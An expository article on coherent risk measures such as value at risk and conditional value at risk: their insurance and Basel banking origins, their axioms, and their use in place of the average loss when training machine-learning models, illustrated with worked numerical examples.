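# Coherent risk measures in place of the average loss in machine learning, and what they mean for individuals

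## What an average loss leaves out

A coherent risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain loss into a single number and meets four consistency requirements, which Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath published in 1999. Insurers and banks have used such rules to set premiums and capital reserves, and most of the rules give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Machine-learning researchers have proposed using them to train and evaluate models instead of the usual average loss. This matters to the people a model makes decisions about, because two models with similar average losses can spread their errors over those people very differently.

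### Losses and their average

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model did on one case. For a model that forecasts house prices, it might be the squared difference between the forecast and the sale price. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and its loss on each word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was 50%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%.

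Training works on a great many such numbers. The training algorithm runs the model on a batch of examples, computes the loss on each, averages the losses, and shifts the model's adjustable parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average. Then it does the same again with more examples. The real target is the expected loss, meaning the average over the whole population of cases that the model will meet in use. Nobody can observe that population in full, so the average over the training examples stands in for it. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, spell out the assumption that links the two: the training examples are independent draws from the same population as the future cases. (Many papers call the expected loss simply "the risk", which invites confusion with the risk measures of finance.)

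Hu, Wang and Lyu (2022), in *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning*, distinguish the individual loss, which scores the model on one example, from the aggregate loss, which combines the scores using a rule they call an aggregator. Practitioners commonly focus on the form of the individual loss and then take the average, which is intuitive and easy to analyse and compute. But the maximum, the median and the mean of the k largest losses are aggregators too. Holland and Tanabe write that, convenience and precedent aside, "there is in principle no reason to restrict ourselves to the mean".

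A model can have a good average loss and still produce bad results. This can happen when a class is rare. For example, if one patient in a hundred has a disease, a model that labels everybody healthy is wrong only 1% of the time but misses every sick patient. A model can also serve a small demographic group poorly, even when the data contain no demographic information. Other cases include rare catastrophes and a population that changes after training.

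### Ten people, two models

Suppose that ten people depend on a model, and that a developer has two candidates.

| | People 1 to 7 | Person 8 | Person 9 | Person 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 each | 1 | 2 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Model B | 2 each | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.4 |

Training that minimises the average loss picks A. Switching to B would raise person 8's loss by two units and the loss of each of the other eight people among the first nine by one unit, while lowering person 10's loss by six. The increases total ten units and the decrease is six, so the average would rise by 0.4. The average weights every unit of loss equally, regardless of who bears it or how much loss that person already bears.

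If the developer looks only at the worst-off fifth, two people out of ten, the order reverses. The two largest losses under A are 10 and 2, with a mean of 6. Under B they are 4 and 3, with a mean of 3.5.

The comparison assumes that a loss of 10 is much worse for a person than a loss of 2. This may not be true of a loss function that an engineer chose because it trains smoothly. In *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2022) make the same point about using aggregators for fairness, which requires a loss function that expresses whatever is relevant to fairness.

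### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

The tail fraction, written τ, is the share of cases, counted from the worst, that a measure covers. In the comparison of the worst two people, τ was 0.2. Two measures use this fraction but behave very differently.

Value at risk (VaR) is a threshold. It is the smallest number t such that at most a share τ of cases have a loss above t:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\tau(L) = \min\{\,t : P(L \le t) \ge 1-\tau\,\}$$

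Under model A, eight of the ten people have a loss of 1, so at τ = 0.2 the VaR is 1. Under model B, only seven people have a loss of 2 or less, so the VaR is 3. By this measure A is much better, and it would still be better if person 10's loss were 10,000, because VaR marks where the tail begins and doesn't depend on how large the losses are beyond that point.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) fills that gap. It is the average loss over the worst share τ of cases, and one can write it as the average of the VaR thresholds for all smaller tail fractions:

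$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(L) = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^\tau \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du$$

Model A's threshold is 10 when u is below 0.1 and 2 when u is between 0.1 and 0.2. The average of these two values is 6, which matches the mean of the two worst losses. Unlike VaR, CVaR is coherent. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) gives the same definition and lists other names for CVaR, including expected shortfall, average value-at-risk and superquantile. Its sample estimate is the average of the largest τN of the N losses, with τN rounded up to a whole number.

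The tail fraction works as a dial:

| τ | Cases that count | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | worst one | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | worst two | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | worst three | 4.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | worst five | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.6 | worst six | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 0.8 | worst eight | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 | all ten | 2.0 | 2.4 |

At τ = 1, every case counts and CVaR is the ordinary average. As τ approaches 0, CVaR becomes the maximum loss; in a group of ten, this happens once τ falls to 0.1. Model B has the lower CVaR for every τ below 0.6, and model A for every τ above it. So a developer who cares about "the worst-off" still has to say how many people that phrase covers. Who they are also depends on the model, since the highest losses can fall on quite different people under two models.

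Notation for CVaR varies between papers, which can mislead anyone comparing them. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, write CVaR with the subscript 0.1 for the average over the worst tenth. Other authors index the measure by 1 − τ and write 0.9 for the same quantity. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) gives the conversion.

The other trap is a popular shorthand that defines CVaR as the expected loss given that the loss is at least the VaR. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) uses it, together with a more general formula that doesn't assume continuity. The shorthand works for losses that vary continuously, but it can be badly wrong when there are ties. Model A's VaR at τ = 0.2 is 1, and all ten people have a loss of at least 1, so the shorthand gives 2.0, the plain average. For model B it gives 3.33, which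 reverses the ranking of the two models.

Gaps between the average and the tail also appear in measured systems. Tetteh and Fleming studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, on simulated navigation tasks with hazards to avoid. Safety rules in this field usually require the average cost of a run to stay within a limit, in this case 25. They point out that a program with zero cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten meets this requirement with an average of 10, although its worst tenth averages four times the limit. Among the five standard algorithms they tested, CPO had an average cost of 19 and a worst-tenth average of 139. Across all the algorithms and tasks, the worst-tenth average was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of those programs also exceeded the limit on average, so CPO is the only clear case in which a program met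 the average requirement while its worst runs went far over the limit.

### Individual cases and group averages

So far the aggregator has combined one loss per person, but it can also combine one loss per group. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, divide the population by a sensitive feature such as race or gender and compute the average loss within each group, called the subgroup loss. The overall average is the mean of the subgroup losses, weighted by group size, so ordinary training already applies an aggregator across groups. Williamson and Menon replace this weighted mean with aggregators that also penalise differences between the groups, such as CVaR.

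The developer's choice of list can change which model comes out ahead. For example, two of the same ten people could form a minority, and the developer could judge each model by its worst group average.

| Minority | Minority average (A, B) | Majority average (A, B) | Worst group average (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People 9 and 10 | 6.0, 3.5 | 1.0, 2.13 | 6.0, 3.5 |
| People 8 and 9 | 1.5, 3.0 | 2.13, 2.25 | 2.13, 3.0 |

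B is better when people 9 and 10 are the minority, and A is better when people 8 and 9 are, although nobody's loss has changed. Person 10 now belongs to the majority, so their loss of 10 is averaged over eight people instead of two. CVaR across individuals is 6 for A and 3.5 for B under either grouping, because it depends only on the distribution of losses and not on who bears them, a property called law invariance. CVaR therefore doesn't show whether the people in the tail all come from one minority.

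Group averages also require the developer to know who belongs to which group. Often nobody has recorded this, or the law forbids collecting it. For such cases, the survey *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) recommends a risk measure across all individuals to get more consistent performance without group labels. This should help because no group that makes up at least a fifth of the population can have an average loss above that of the worst fifth. Under model B, for example, no two of the ten people can have an average loss above 3.5. Holland and Tanabe present a broader guarantee of this sort for a family of worst-case objectives. The worst-fifth bound can be loose, though, since the worst fifth may be people with nothing in common.

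*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) describes a scheme that combines the two levels. It applies one coherent risk measure to each of several kinds of error, then uses another to aggregate the results.

Person 10's loss of 10 might show that model A suits this person badly, or it might be bad luck that would not recur. According to *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026), the standard practice is to compute CVaR across training examples, not over the possible outcomes for each input. The tail then mixes unlucky outcomes with inputs on which the model does poorly in general. Suppose one person's loss is always 3 and another's is 0 or 4 with equal chance. Their separate worst-quarter averages are 3 and 4, with a mean of 3.5. If their outcomes are pooled, the worst quarter consists entirely of the second person's bad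 outcomes and averages 4. The pooled figure is never lower than the mean of the separate ones, so a low pooled figure implies a low tail for the typical input, but it implies much less about any particular person.

### Four views and two questions

Researchers hold roughly four views on how to aggregate losses. The first is to keep the average. Rational choice theory supports this, because an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms must rank uncertain prospects by an expected value. On this view, if a loss of 10 is more than ten times as bad as a loss of 1, the loss function should be changed. The second, from Fröhlich and Williamson, is to replace the expectation with a coherent risk measure, preferably a "spectral" one, which averages the ranked losses with weights that never fall as the losses get worse. The third, from Williamson and Menon, is to protect the worst-served groups.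 The fourth is to doubt that any aggregate can represent an individual. *Insights From Insurance for Fair Machine Learning* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2023) develops this doubt from the history of insurance, where risk became calculable only as a property of a population. Williamson co-wrote the works cited for the last three views, so these are not rival camps.

The views differ over two questions of fact as much as over principle. The first is how much average performance is lost by protecting the worst-off. In the ten-person example, the average loss rises by 0.4, a fifth of model A's average loss, but real figures vary a great deal. Löhr and colleagues report that their method avoided catastrophic decisions with little reduction in expected performance. On one of Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tasks, four families of stricter safety constraints drove task performance towards zero and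 still left the tail far above budget. On simulated locomotion tasks, several methods brought the tail within budget without such a collapse. The second question is whether a model can learn such an objective from data at all. At τ = 0.01, a data set of 10,000 examples has only 100 in the tail. Löhr and colleagues warn that estimates are most prone to error in the tail, on which the objective depends.

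## From insurance premiums to the axioms of coherence

Risk measures grew out of the problem of pricing insurance, since an insurer has to set a premium before it knows what a policy will cost. OpenActTexts' *Premium Foundations*, a chapter of an open actuarial textbook, takes the expected claim as the baseline price. If the insurer sells many similar, independent policies, the average claim will be close to the expected claim, so charging everyone that amount roughly covers the payments. The approximation breaks down when there are few policies or very large ones, such as a single contract that insures all of a corporation's buildings against fire.

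Even an insurer with many policies has to charge more than its expected claims. Total claims vary from year to year, the insurer must hold capital to pay them in a bad year, and the investors who provide that capital expect a return on it. Actuaries call the extra amount a loading. A premium principle is a rule for calculating the premium from the distribution of claims.

Bühlmann (1985), in *Premium Calculation from Top Down*, derived the loading from the insurer's chance of going bankrupt. Write S for a year's total claims, Π for the year's premiums after costs, and R₀ for the starting capital. Bühlmann leaves out interest and assumes that claims in different years are independent and follow the same distribution. The probability that the insurer ever runs out of money is then at most $e^{-kR_0}$, where k is the positive number that satisfies $e^{k\Pi} = E[e^{kS}]$. An insurer that will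 tolerate a ruin probability of ψ, say 1%, can therefore set $k = |\ln\psi|/R_0$ and charge

$$\Pi = \frac{1}{k}\ln E[e^{kS}] \;\approx\; E[S] + \frac{k}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[S]$$

The exact formula is called the exponential principle, and the approximation is called the variance principle. Less capital or a lower tolerance for ruin makes k larger, which raises the loading. Bühlmann then includes the yearly return i that investors require. The insurer can choose the amount of capital that minimizes the total premium, which is then $E[S] + \sqrt{2i\,|\ln\psi|}\;\sigma$, where σ is the standard deviation of total claims.

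In Bühlmann's example, an insurer covers five large risks with an expected claim of 5 each and twenty small ones with an expected claim of 1 each, so it expects to pay out 45 a year. With a ruin probability of 1% and a 5% return for investors, it needs capital of 81.71 and total premiums of 53.17. Bühlmann splits the loading in proportion to variance, so the premium is 6.41 for each large risk, 28% above its expected claim, and 1.06 for each small one, less than 6% above. If the portfolio doubles, the premium for a large risk falls to 6.00, although the risk itself has not changed.

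So the price depends partly on whom else the insurer covers, and Bühlmann criticises actuaries who look for the correct premium for one risk without checking the total. Föllmer and Knispel (2011) describe the limiting case, in which the premium per contract approaches the expected claim as a portfolio of similar contracts grows. An older dispute, between solidarity and actuarial fairness, concerns how the members of a pool ought to share its costs.

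### Distorting the probabilities

Loadings that use the standard deviation can give one risk a higher premium than another that always costs at least as much. Suppose that the premium is the expected claim plus one standard deviation. A risk that costs 100 for certain has a premium of 100. A risk that costs 100 with probability 90%, and otherwise nothing, has an expected claim of 90 and a standard deviation of 30, so its premium is 120.

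Wang (1996), in *Premium Calculation by Transforming the Layer Premium Density*, avoids this by adjusting the probabilities. For a loss that is never negative, the expected loss equals the area under the curve P(L > t), which gives the probability that the loss exceeds each amount t. Wang passes every point on this curve through an increasing, concave function g, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1, before taking the area:

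$$H_g(L) = \int_0^\infty g\big(P(L>t)\big)\,dt$$

A concave function of this kind never lies below the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so it raises the probabilities, small ones by the largest factor. The premium therefore lies between the expected loss and the maximum loss. Wang also proved that the premium for two risks together is never more than the sum of their separate premiums, however the risks depend on each other.

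The simplest choice is g(u) = uʳ, with r between 0 and 1. *Implementation of Proportional Hazards Transforms in Ratemaking* (Wang, 1998) applies it to a warranty on a new line of microcomputers. A repair costs $100 and the best estimate of the breakdown probability is 1%, so the expected cost is $1. If experts agree on the 1%, Wang uses r = 0.97, which gives a premium of $1.15. If they disagree, r = 0.87 gives $1.82. The loading is proportionally heavier for rarer events: with r = 0.87, the premium is 2.45 times the expected cost when the breakdown probability is 0.1%, but only 1.35 times when it is 10%. Wang concedes that no theoretical formula can be called the right one. The actuary picks r by judgement, much as a developer who trains on the worst cases has to pick τ.

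*Risk Measures*, a review of the field by He, Kou and Peng (2022), shows that VaR and CVaR both have the same form as Wang's premium. For CVaR, g multiplies each probability by 1/τ and caps the result at 1, which makes g concave. For VaR, g is 0 up to τ and then jumps to 1, so it isn't concave and Wang's result on combined risks doesn't apply.

### Banks adopt value at risk

Banks nevertheless settled on VaR. For decades the standard measure of a portfolio's risk had been the variance of its returns, which Harry Markowitz made central to portfolio theory in 1952. Variance counts an unexpected gain as heavily as an unexpected loss. According to Mitra (2009), in *Risk Measures in Quantitative Finance*, J.P. Morgan created VaR in 1994, apparently to measure risk across the whole bank with a single number. Mitra writes that in 1995 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international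 standards for bank regulation, made VaR the basis of the capital that banks must hold against movements in market prices.

VaR can also be naturally read as a reserve. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) starts with a supervisor who decides which financial positions are acceptable. The risk of a position is the smallest amount of cash that would make it acceptable. If the supervisor accepts any position whose chance of a shortfall is at most τ, this amount is the VaR.

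Two small loan books illustrate the consequence. Suppose each loan of 100 has a 4% chance of default, in which case the bank loses all of it, and defaults are independent. The supervisor sets τ at 0.05, the 95% level.

| Position | Loses 0 | Loses 100 | Loses 200 | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loan of 100 | 96% | 4% | – | 0 | 80 |
| Two loans of 100 to different borrowers | 92.16% | 7.68% | 0.16% | 100 | 103.2 |
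| One loan of 200 to a single borrower | 96% | – | 4% | 0 | 160 |

A single loan has a VaR of 0, because its 4% chance of default is within the 5% limit. With two loans, the chance of at least one default is 7.84%, which is over the limit, so the VaR is 100. The bank therefore needs a reserve of 100 for the two loans together, but none for either loan on its own. It could bring the reserve back to zero by lending the whole 200 to one borrower, even though that is riskier.

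CVaR sensibly ranks lending to two borrowers as less risky than lending everything to one. For one loan, the worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 4% in which the bank loses 100 and 1% in which it loses nothing, so the average loss is 80. For the pair, the worst 5% consist of the 0.16% in which both loans default and 4.84% in which one does. The average loss is (0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100) / 5 = 103.2, well below the 160 that the bank would need if it reserved for each loan separately or lent everything to one borrower.

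Föllmer and Weber note that VaR avoids this failure when losses follow a normal distribution and τ is no more than a half. The failure arises with lumpy losses such as defaults, and lumpy losses are common in machine learning too. If a model wrongly rejects 4% of loan applicants, and the loss is 0 for everyone else, its VaR at τ = 0.05 is 0 no matter how much harm a rejection does.

### The four axioms

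*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) examined the methods that exchanges, regulators and banks were using, including VaR, and proposed four properties that any sensible measure should have. Here ρ(L) is the reserve for an uncertain loss L.

| Axiom | Formula | Meaning for a capital reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If L₁ ≤ L₂ in every scenario, then ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂) | A position that never loses more than another never needs a larger reserve |
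| Translation invariance | ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c | An extra loss that is certain needs an equal extra reserve, and adding cash cuts the requirement by the same amount |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(λL) = λρ(L) for λ > 0 | Doubling a position doubles its reserve |
| Subadditivity | ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂) | Two positions together never need more than their separate reserves combined |

(Finance papers usually write the formulas for a position's net worth instead of its loss, which reverses some of the signs.)

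Translation invariance makes ρ an amount of money. Once the bank has set aside ρ(L), the remaining risk is ρ(L − ρ(L)) = 0. Subadditivity lets a bank's managers set a limit for each trading desk, knowing that the limits add up to enough for the whole bank. VaR satisfies the first three axioms in the table but fails subadditivity, as in the example of the two loans. The standard-deviation loading fails monotonicity, as the certain loss of 100 showed.

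The ordinary average satisfies all four axioms, and so does the maximum, so coherence doesn't determine whether a model should be judged by its average loss or by the tail of its losses. It does rule out some tail measures, VaR in particular. According to He and colleagues, the statistician Peter Huber had already used the same set of axioms in 1981.

Subadditivity needs a different justification in machine learning than in banking. In a bank, the scenarios are possible futures of one balance sheet, and a single reserve covers whichever one occurs. In machine learning, the scenarios are usually different people, and nobody holds a reserve that could compensate person 10 in the earlier example. The sum L₁ + L₂ also adds two losses that fall on the same person, rather than pooling the losses of two people. Diversification is therefore a weak reason to want the axiom in machine learning. A better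 reason is that subadditivity and positive homogeneity together limit the risk of a blend of two models. If the blend gives each person the average of their losses under the two models, its risk is no higher than the average of the two models' risks.

### Dropping proportionality

Positive homogeneity is the axiom that bankers find hardest to accept. As Föllmer and Weber point out, under a coherent measure an acceptable position remains acceptable however many times the bank multiplies it. But a bank that needs to sell a huge holding in a hurry will push the price down, so a position ten times as large can be more than ten times as risky. In 2002 Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied replaced positive homogeneity and subadditivity with one weaker condition, convexity:

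$$\rho\big(wL_1 + (1-w)L_2\big) \le w\,\rho(L_1) + (1-w)\,\rho(L_2), \qquad 0 \le w \le 1$$

Two other teams independently proposed the same idea around that time. A measure that satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance and convexity is called a convex risk measure. Convexity means that a mixture of two positions never needs a larger reserve than the weighted average of their reserves, so diversification still helps, but the reserve can grow faster than the position. All coherent measures are convex, and a convex measure that is also positively homogeneous is coherent.

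Bühlmann's exponential principle is convex but not coherent. With k = 0.01, the loan of 100 with a 4% chance of default needs a reserve of 6.6. A loan of 200 to the same borrower needs 22.8, and a loan of 1,000 needs 678, about a hundred times the reserve for the loan of 100. CVaR at τ = 0.05 gives reserves of 80, 160 and 800 for the same three loans.

*Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage* (2022) gives a further argument against proportional (positively homogeneous) measures. In some markets, an investor can, roughly speaking, raise the expected return without limit while the measured risk stays low. A regulator who uses such a measure cannot rule this out in advance, unless the measure is as strict as using the worst possible loss. The paper concludes that limits on portfolios should use a broader class of measures.

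I find this less worrying for machine learning, where nobody can buy a million copies of a person's loss.

A practical reason to keep proportionality in machine learning is that rescaling the loss then never changes how a coherent measure ranks models. The k in the exponential principle depends on the units of the loss, so a developer who rescales the loss function and forgets to adjust k can change which model ranks first.

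### Expected shortfall in the Basel rules

The Basel Committee chose a coherent measure when it replaced VaR. It consulted on new rules for banks' trading positions in *Fundamental review of the trading book*, published them in *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016) and revised them in 2019. *Internal models approach*, the chapter now in force, requires banks to compute expected shortfall (the usual name for CVaR in finance) every day at the 97.5% level, or τ = 0.025. They must do this for each trading desk that has permission to use the bank's own models, and for the whole bank.

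The old rules used VaR at the 99% level. For a normal distribution with mean zero, this is 2.33 standard deviations and expected shortfall at 97.5% is 2.34, so the change makes almost no difference to a bank with normally distributed losses. It raises the requirement for banks whose extreme losses are larger than a normal distribution would predict.

Banks must also calibrate the figure to a period of stress, which is the 12 months in which their current portfolio would have lost the most, in a record that goes back at least to 2007. Separately from the risk measure, the rules account for the difficulty of selling assets by assuming that a bank needs between 10 and 120 days to exit a position, depending on the type of asset.

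The Committee gives banks only partial credit for diversification. A bank computes expected shortfall for all its modelled positions together, then separately for interest rates, equities, foreign exchange, commodities and credit spreads, and adds up the separate figures. The requirement is halfway between the joint figure and the sum. If the two loans above belonged to different classes, the reserve would be 131.6, halfway between 103.2 and 160. Subadditivity guarantees that the joint figure never exceeds the sum, but the joint figure can still be wrong if the bank has modelled the links between markets incorrectly.

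The 2016 standard was due to take effect in 2019, but the Committee postponed it twice, first to 1 January 2022 and then, in March 2020, to 1 January 2023. The Committee's standards have no legal force until national authorities adopt them. *The Tower of Basel III*, by the consultancy Grant Thornton, describes implementation in the European Union, Britain and the United States as fragmented, so the Committee's date does not reliably show when a particular bank has to comply.

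### Objections from within finance

Artzner and colleagues justified subadditivity with the intuition that "a merger does not create extra risk". He and colleagues dispute the axiom, replying that a merger may create extra risk. One reason is limited liability. If two businesses are separate companies, one can fail while the other survives, but after a merger the losses of one can bankrupt both. Some researchers therefore require subadditivity only for positions that always move in the same direction, such as a share and an option to buy it.

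For bank regulation, He and colleagues prefer median shortfall, which is the median of the worst share τ of losses instead of their mean. It equals VaR at half the tail fraction, so at τ = 0.05 it is VaR at 0.025. This works well for the two loans, since each has a median shortfall of 100 and so does the pair. But if the chance of default is 2% instead of 4%, each loan has a median shortfall of 0 and the pair still has 100, which is the same failure as VaR's, further into the tail.

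Another objection is that expected shortfall is sensitive to extreme data. Under the classical definition, which the statistician Frank Hampel gave in 1971, a statistic is robust if corrupting a tiny share of the data can't change it much. VaR generally meets this definition, but expected shortfall doesn't. In the ten-person example, raising person 10's loss under model A from 10 to 10,000 doesn't affect the VaR, but it raises the CVaR at τ = 0.2 from 6 to 5,001. This sensitivity is a serious defect if the 10,000 is a recording error, but if the loss is real, the VaR doesn't reflect a disaster for person 10.

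The ordinary average also fails Hampel's test, and in the example it goes from 2 to 1,001. Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness*, call the division into robust and non-robust measures artificial, because there is a continuum between them. They developed a scale from 0 to 1 for convex measures, and Föllmer and Weber report that expected shortfall gets the top score on it. That is reassuring in principle, but in practice one bad data point in the tail still moves CVaR 1/τ times as far as it moves the average, which is forty times as far at the Basel level.

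The most technical objection concerns checking forecasts. A quantity is elicitable if some scoring rule gives the lowest expected score to the forecaster who reports its true value. The mean is elicitable, with squared error as the score. VaR is also elicitable, with a score that adds 1 − τ for each unit by which the forecast is too low and τ for each unit by which it is too high. Expected shortfall is not elicitable, because no such scoring rule exists for it.

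A small example shows why. At τ = 0.5, a position that always loses 3 has an expected shortfall of 3, and so does one that loses 6 with probability 25% and otherwise nothing. If a coin toss decides which position the bank holds, the possible losses are 6 with probability 12.5%, 3 with probability 50% and 0 with probability 37.5%. The worst half averages 3.75, so the expected shortfall is 3.75. If a suitable score existed, a forecast of 3 would have the lowest expected score for each position. It would then also be the best forecast under the coin toss, where the expected score is the average of the two positions' expected scores. Since 3 is not the expected shortfall there, no such score can exist.

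This makes it harder to rank two banks' forecasts of expected shortfall. A developer can still train a model to have a low CVaR, because that involves comparing the losses of models, not scoring a forecast of a tail average.

Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel gave the main reply in 2016 by proving that expected shortfall is elicitable jointly with VaR. A forecaster reports both numbers and receives one score for the pair. In the example, the VaR at τ = 0.5 is 3 for the certain loss and 0 for the other position, so the correct pairs differ and the coin-toss argument no longer applies. Anyone who wants a single number that is both elicitable and coherent has to use expectiles, as Föllmer and Weber explain. An expectile minimises a squared error that counts losses above the forecast more heavily than losses below it. Expectiles are harder to explain to a bank's board than the average of the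 worst 2.5% of days.

Backtesting, which means checking a single bank's model against actual losses, doesn't need a scoring rule. Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely proposed several direct tests in 2014. In one of them, the supervisor takes the days on which the loss exceeded the VaR, divides each loss by that day's forecast of expected shortfall, and checks whether the average ratio is close to 1. The Basel Committee chose a simpler method in its *Calculation of RWA for market risk*. Banks set their capital with expected shortfall but backtest their models with VaR, by counting the days in the past year on which losses exceeded the forecast. Scarce data limit any such test, since only about six of a year's roughly 250 trading days fall in the worst 2.5%.

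## How the measures work mathematically

Training a model to have a low CVaR means reducing losses in the tail, the cases with the largest losses, but those cases change whenever the training algorithm adjusts the model. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, avoided this problem for investment portfolios with a formula that doesn't require identifying the tail first.

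### CVaR as a minimum over thresholds

The formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(L) = \min_t \Big\{\, t + \frac{1}{\tau}\,E\big[(L-t)_+\big] \Big\}$$

where $(L-t)_+$ is the amount by which a loss exceeds t, or 0 if it doesn't. Write F(t) for the expression in braces.

When t equals the VaR, everyone outside the worst share τ has a loss of at most t, so the excess $E[(L-t)_+]$ comes entirely from people in the tail. Dividing this excess by τ gives its average over those people, and adding t gives their average loss, so F equals CVaR.

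Raising t slightly increases the first term of F by the same amount and decreases the second by that amount times P(L > t)/τ. F therefore decreases if more than a share τ of people have losses above t, and increases if fewer do, so its lowest point is at the VaR.

Under model A in the ten-person example, eight people have a loss of 1, person 9 has a loss of 2 and person 10 has a loss of 10. With τ = 0.2:

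| t | Average excess over t | F(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10.0 |

The minimum is 6, which is the mean of the two worst losses. Every t from 1 to 2 gives this minimum, because exactly two people have losses above any threshold from 1 up to just below 2. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that the lower end of this range, here 1, is the VaR. Under model B, F reaches its minimum of 3.5 only at t = 3. A developer who guesses t wrongly will overstate the CVaR.

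The original proof assumed that losses vary continuously, so it did not cover a population of ten people. The follow-up paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the results to discrete losses, which any finite data set has.

### Why a convex problem stays convex

A training problem is convex if, as the model's parameters move in a straight line from any one setting to another, the graph of the objective never rises above the line joining its endpoints. A convex problem has no local minimum worse than the global one, so an algorithm that keeps going downhill ends at the best model.

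If each person's loss L is convex in the parameters, then L − t is convex in the parameters and t together. Replacing negative values with 0, averaging over people and adding t all preserve convexity. So the developer can treat t as one more parameter and minimise F over all the parameters at once. The result is the model with the lowest CVaR, along with a t that normally equals its VaR.

VaR has no such guarantee. Suppose that model C gives persons 1 and 2 a loss of 10 and everyone else 0, and that model D does the same to persons 3 and 4. At τ = 0.2, both models have a VaR of 0. A model halfway between them that gives each of the four people a loss of 5 has a VaR of 5, because four people out of ten now have a loss above 0. The VaR therefore rises between two models that both have a low VaR, and an algorithm can get stuck on either side of the rise. The CVaR is 10 for C, 10 for D and 5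 for the model between them.

If each loss is also a straight-line function of the parameters, as a portfolio's loss is, the problem becomes a linear programme, which standard software can solve. The programme has one extra variable $u_i$ per case, which must be at least 0 and at least $L_i - t$, and it minimises $t + \sum_i u_i/(\tau N)$, where N is the number of cases.

Neural network losses aren't convex in the parameters, but developers can still adapt the usual stochastic training methods to F, because it is an average over cases and adds one parameter.

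Rockafellar and Uryasev also describe a case where the choice of measure makes no difference. If losses are normally distributed, τ is at most a half, and the investor's minimum required return is binding, the portfolio with the lowest CVaR also has the lowest VaR and variance. This is because normal distributions with the same mean differ only in their spread. The measures rank models A and B differently because the models' loss distributions also differ in shape.

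### CVaR as the worst reweighting

CVaR is also the largest expected loss that anyone can produce by changing the weights of the cases, provided that no case gets more than 1/τ times its original weight:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(L) = \max_q \sum_i q_i L_i, \qquad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\tau N}, \quad \sum_i q_i = 1$$

In the example, each person starts with a weight of 0.1, and at τ = 0.2 the cap is five times that, or 0.5. For model A, the worst reweighting puts 0.5 each on person 10 and person 9, which gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.

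To see that the two formulas agree, take any permitted weights and any t:

$$\sum_i q_i L_i = t + \sum_i q_i (L_i - t) \;\le\; t + \sum_i q_i (L_i - t)_+ \;\le\; t + \frac{1}{\tau N}\sum_i (L_i - t)_+ = F(t)$$

The first step uses the weights summing to one, the next drops the negative terms, and the last applies the cap. So no permitted reweighting can give more than F(t), for any t. The reweighting above gives 6 and F(1) is also 6, so 6 is both the most that any permitted reweighting can give and the smallest value of F.

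The weights also define the CVaR when τN isn't a whole number. At τ = 0.25 the cap is 0.4, so persons 10 and 9 each get a weight of 0.4, and the remaining 0.2 goes to a person with a loss of 1. The CVaR is 4 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 5.0. The simpler estimate, which rounds 2.5 people up to three, gives 4.33.

*Coherent Risk from Finite Models* (Kania, 2026) gives a reason to prefer the exact version. A family of coherent estimates, one for each sample size, describes a single population measure only if copying every case leaves the estimate unchanged. With two copies of each person, the worst quarter is five people with losses of 10, 10, 2, 2 and 1, and their mean is 5.0. The rounded estimate therefore rises from 4.33 to 5.0, although the distribution of losses hasn't changed.

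Minimising CVaR is thus like ordinary training on reweighted data, except that the weights depend on the model and are not known in advance. In *Risk-Averse Classification* (2018), Vitt, Dentcheva and Xiong prove a version of this for classifiers. Their method lets the developer apply a different risk measure to the errors in each category, so that missing a rare event can count differently from raising a false alarm.

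### Distributionally robust optimisation

The reweighted cases form a different population in which people like persons 9 and 10 are more common. A model's CVaR at τ = 0.2 is therefore its expected loss under the most damaging shift that makes no kind of case more than five times as common. Reweighting only multiplies the weights of cases already in the data, so CVaR does not protect against kinds of cases that are missing from it.

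Every coherent risk measure has this form. Under a continuity condition, for each one there is a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of probability distributions such that

$$\rho(L) = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} E_Q[L]$$

where "sup" means the maximum, or the value approached if no distribution attains it. One direction is easy to check. The expected loss under any single distribution satisfies the four axioms of coherence, and taking the largest of several expected losses preserves them. Subadditivity holds, for instance, because a distribution that is worst for L₁ + L₂ can't give L₁ more than its own worst case does.

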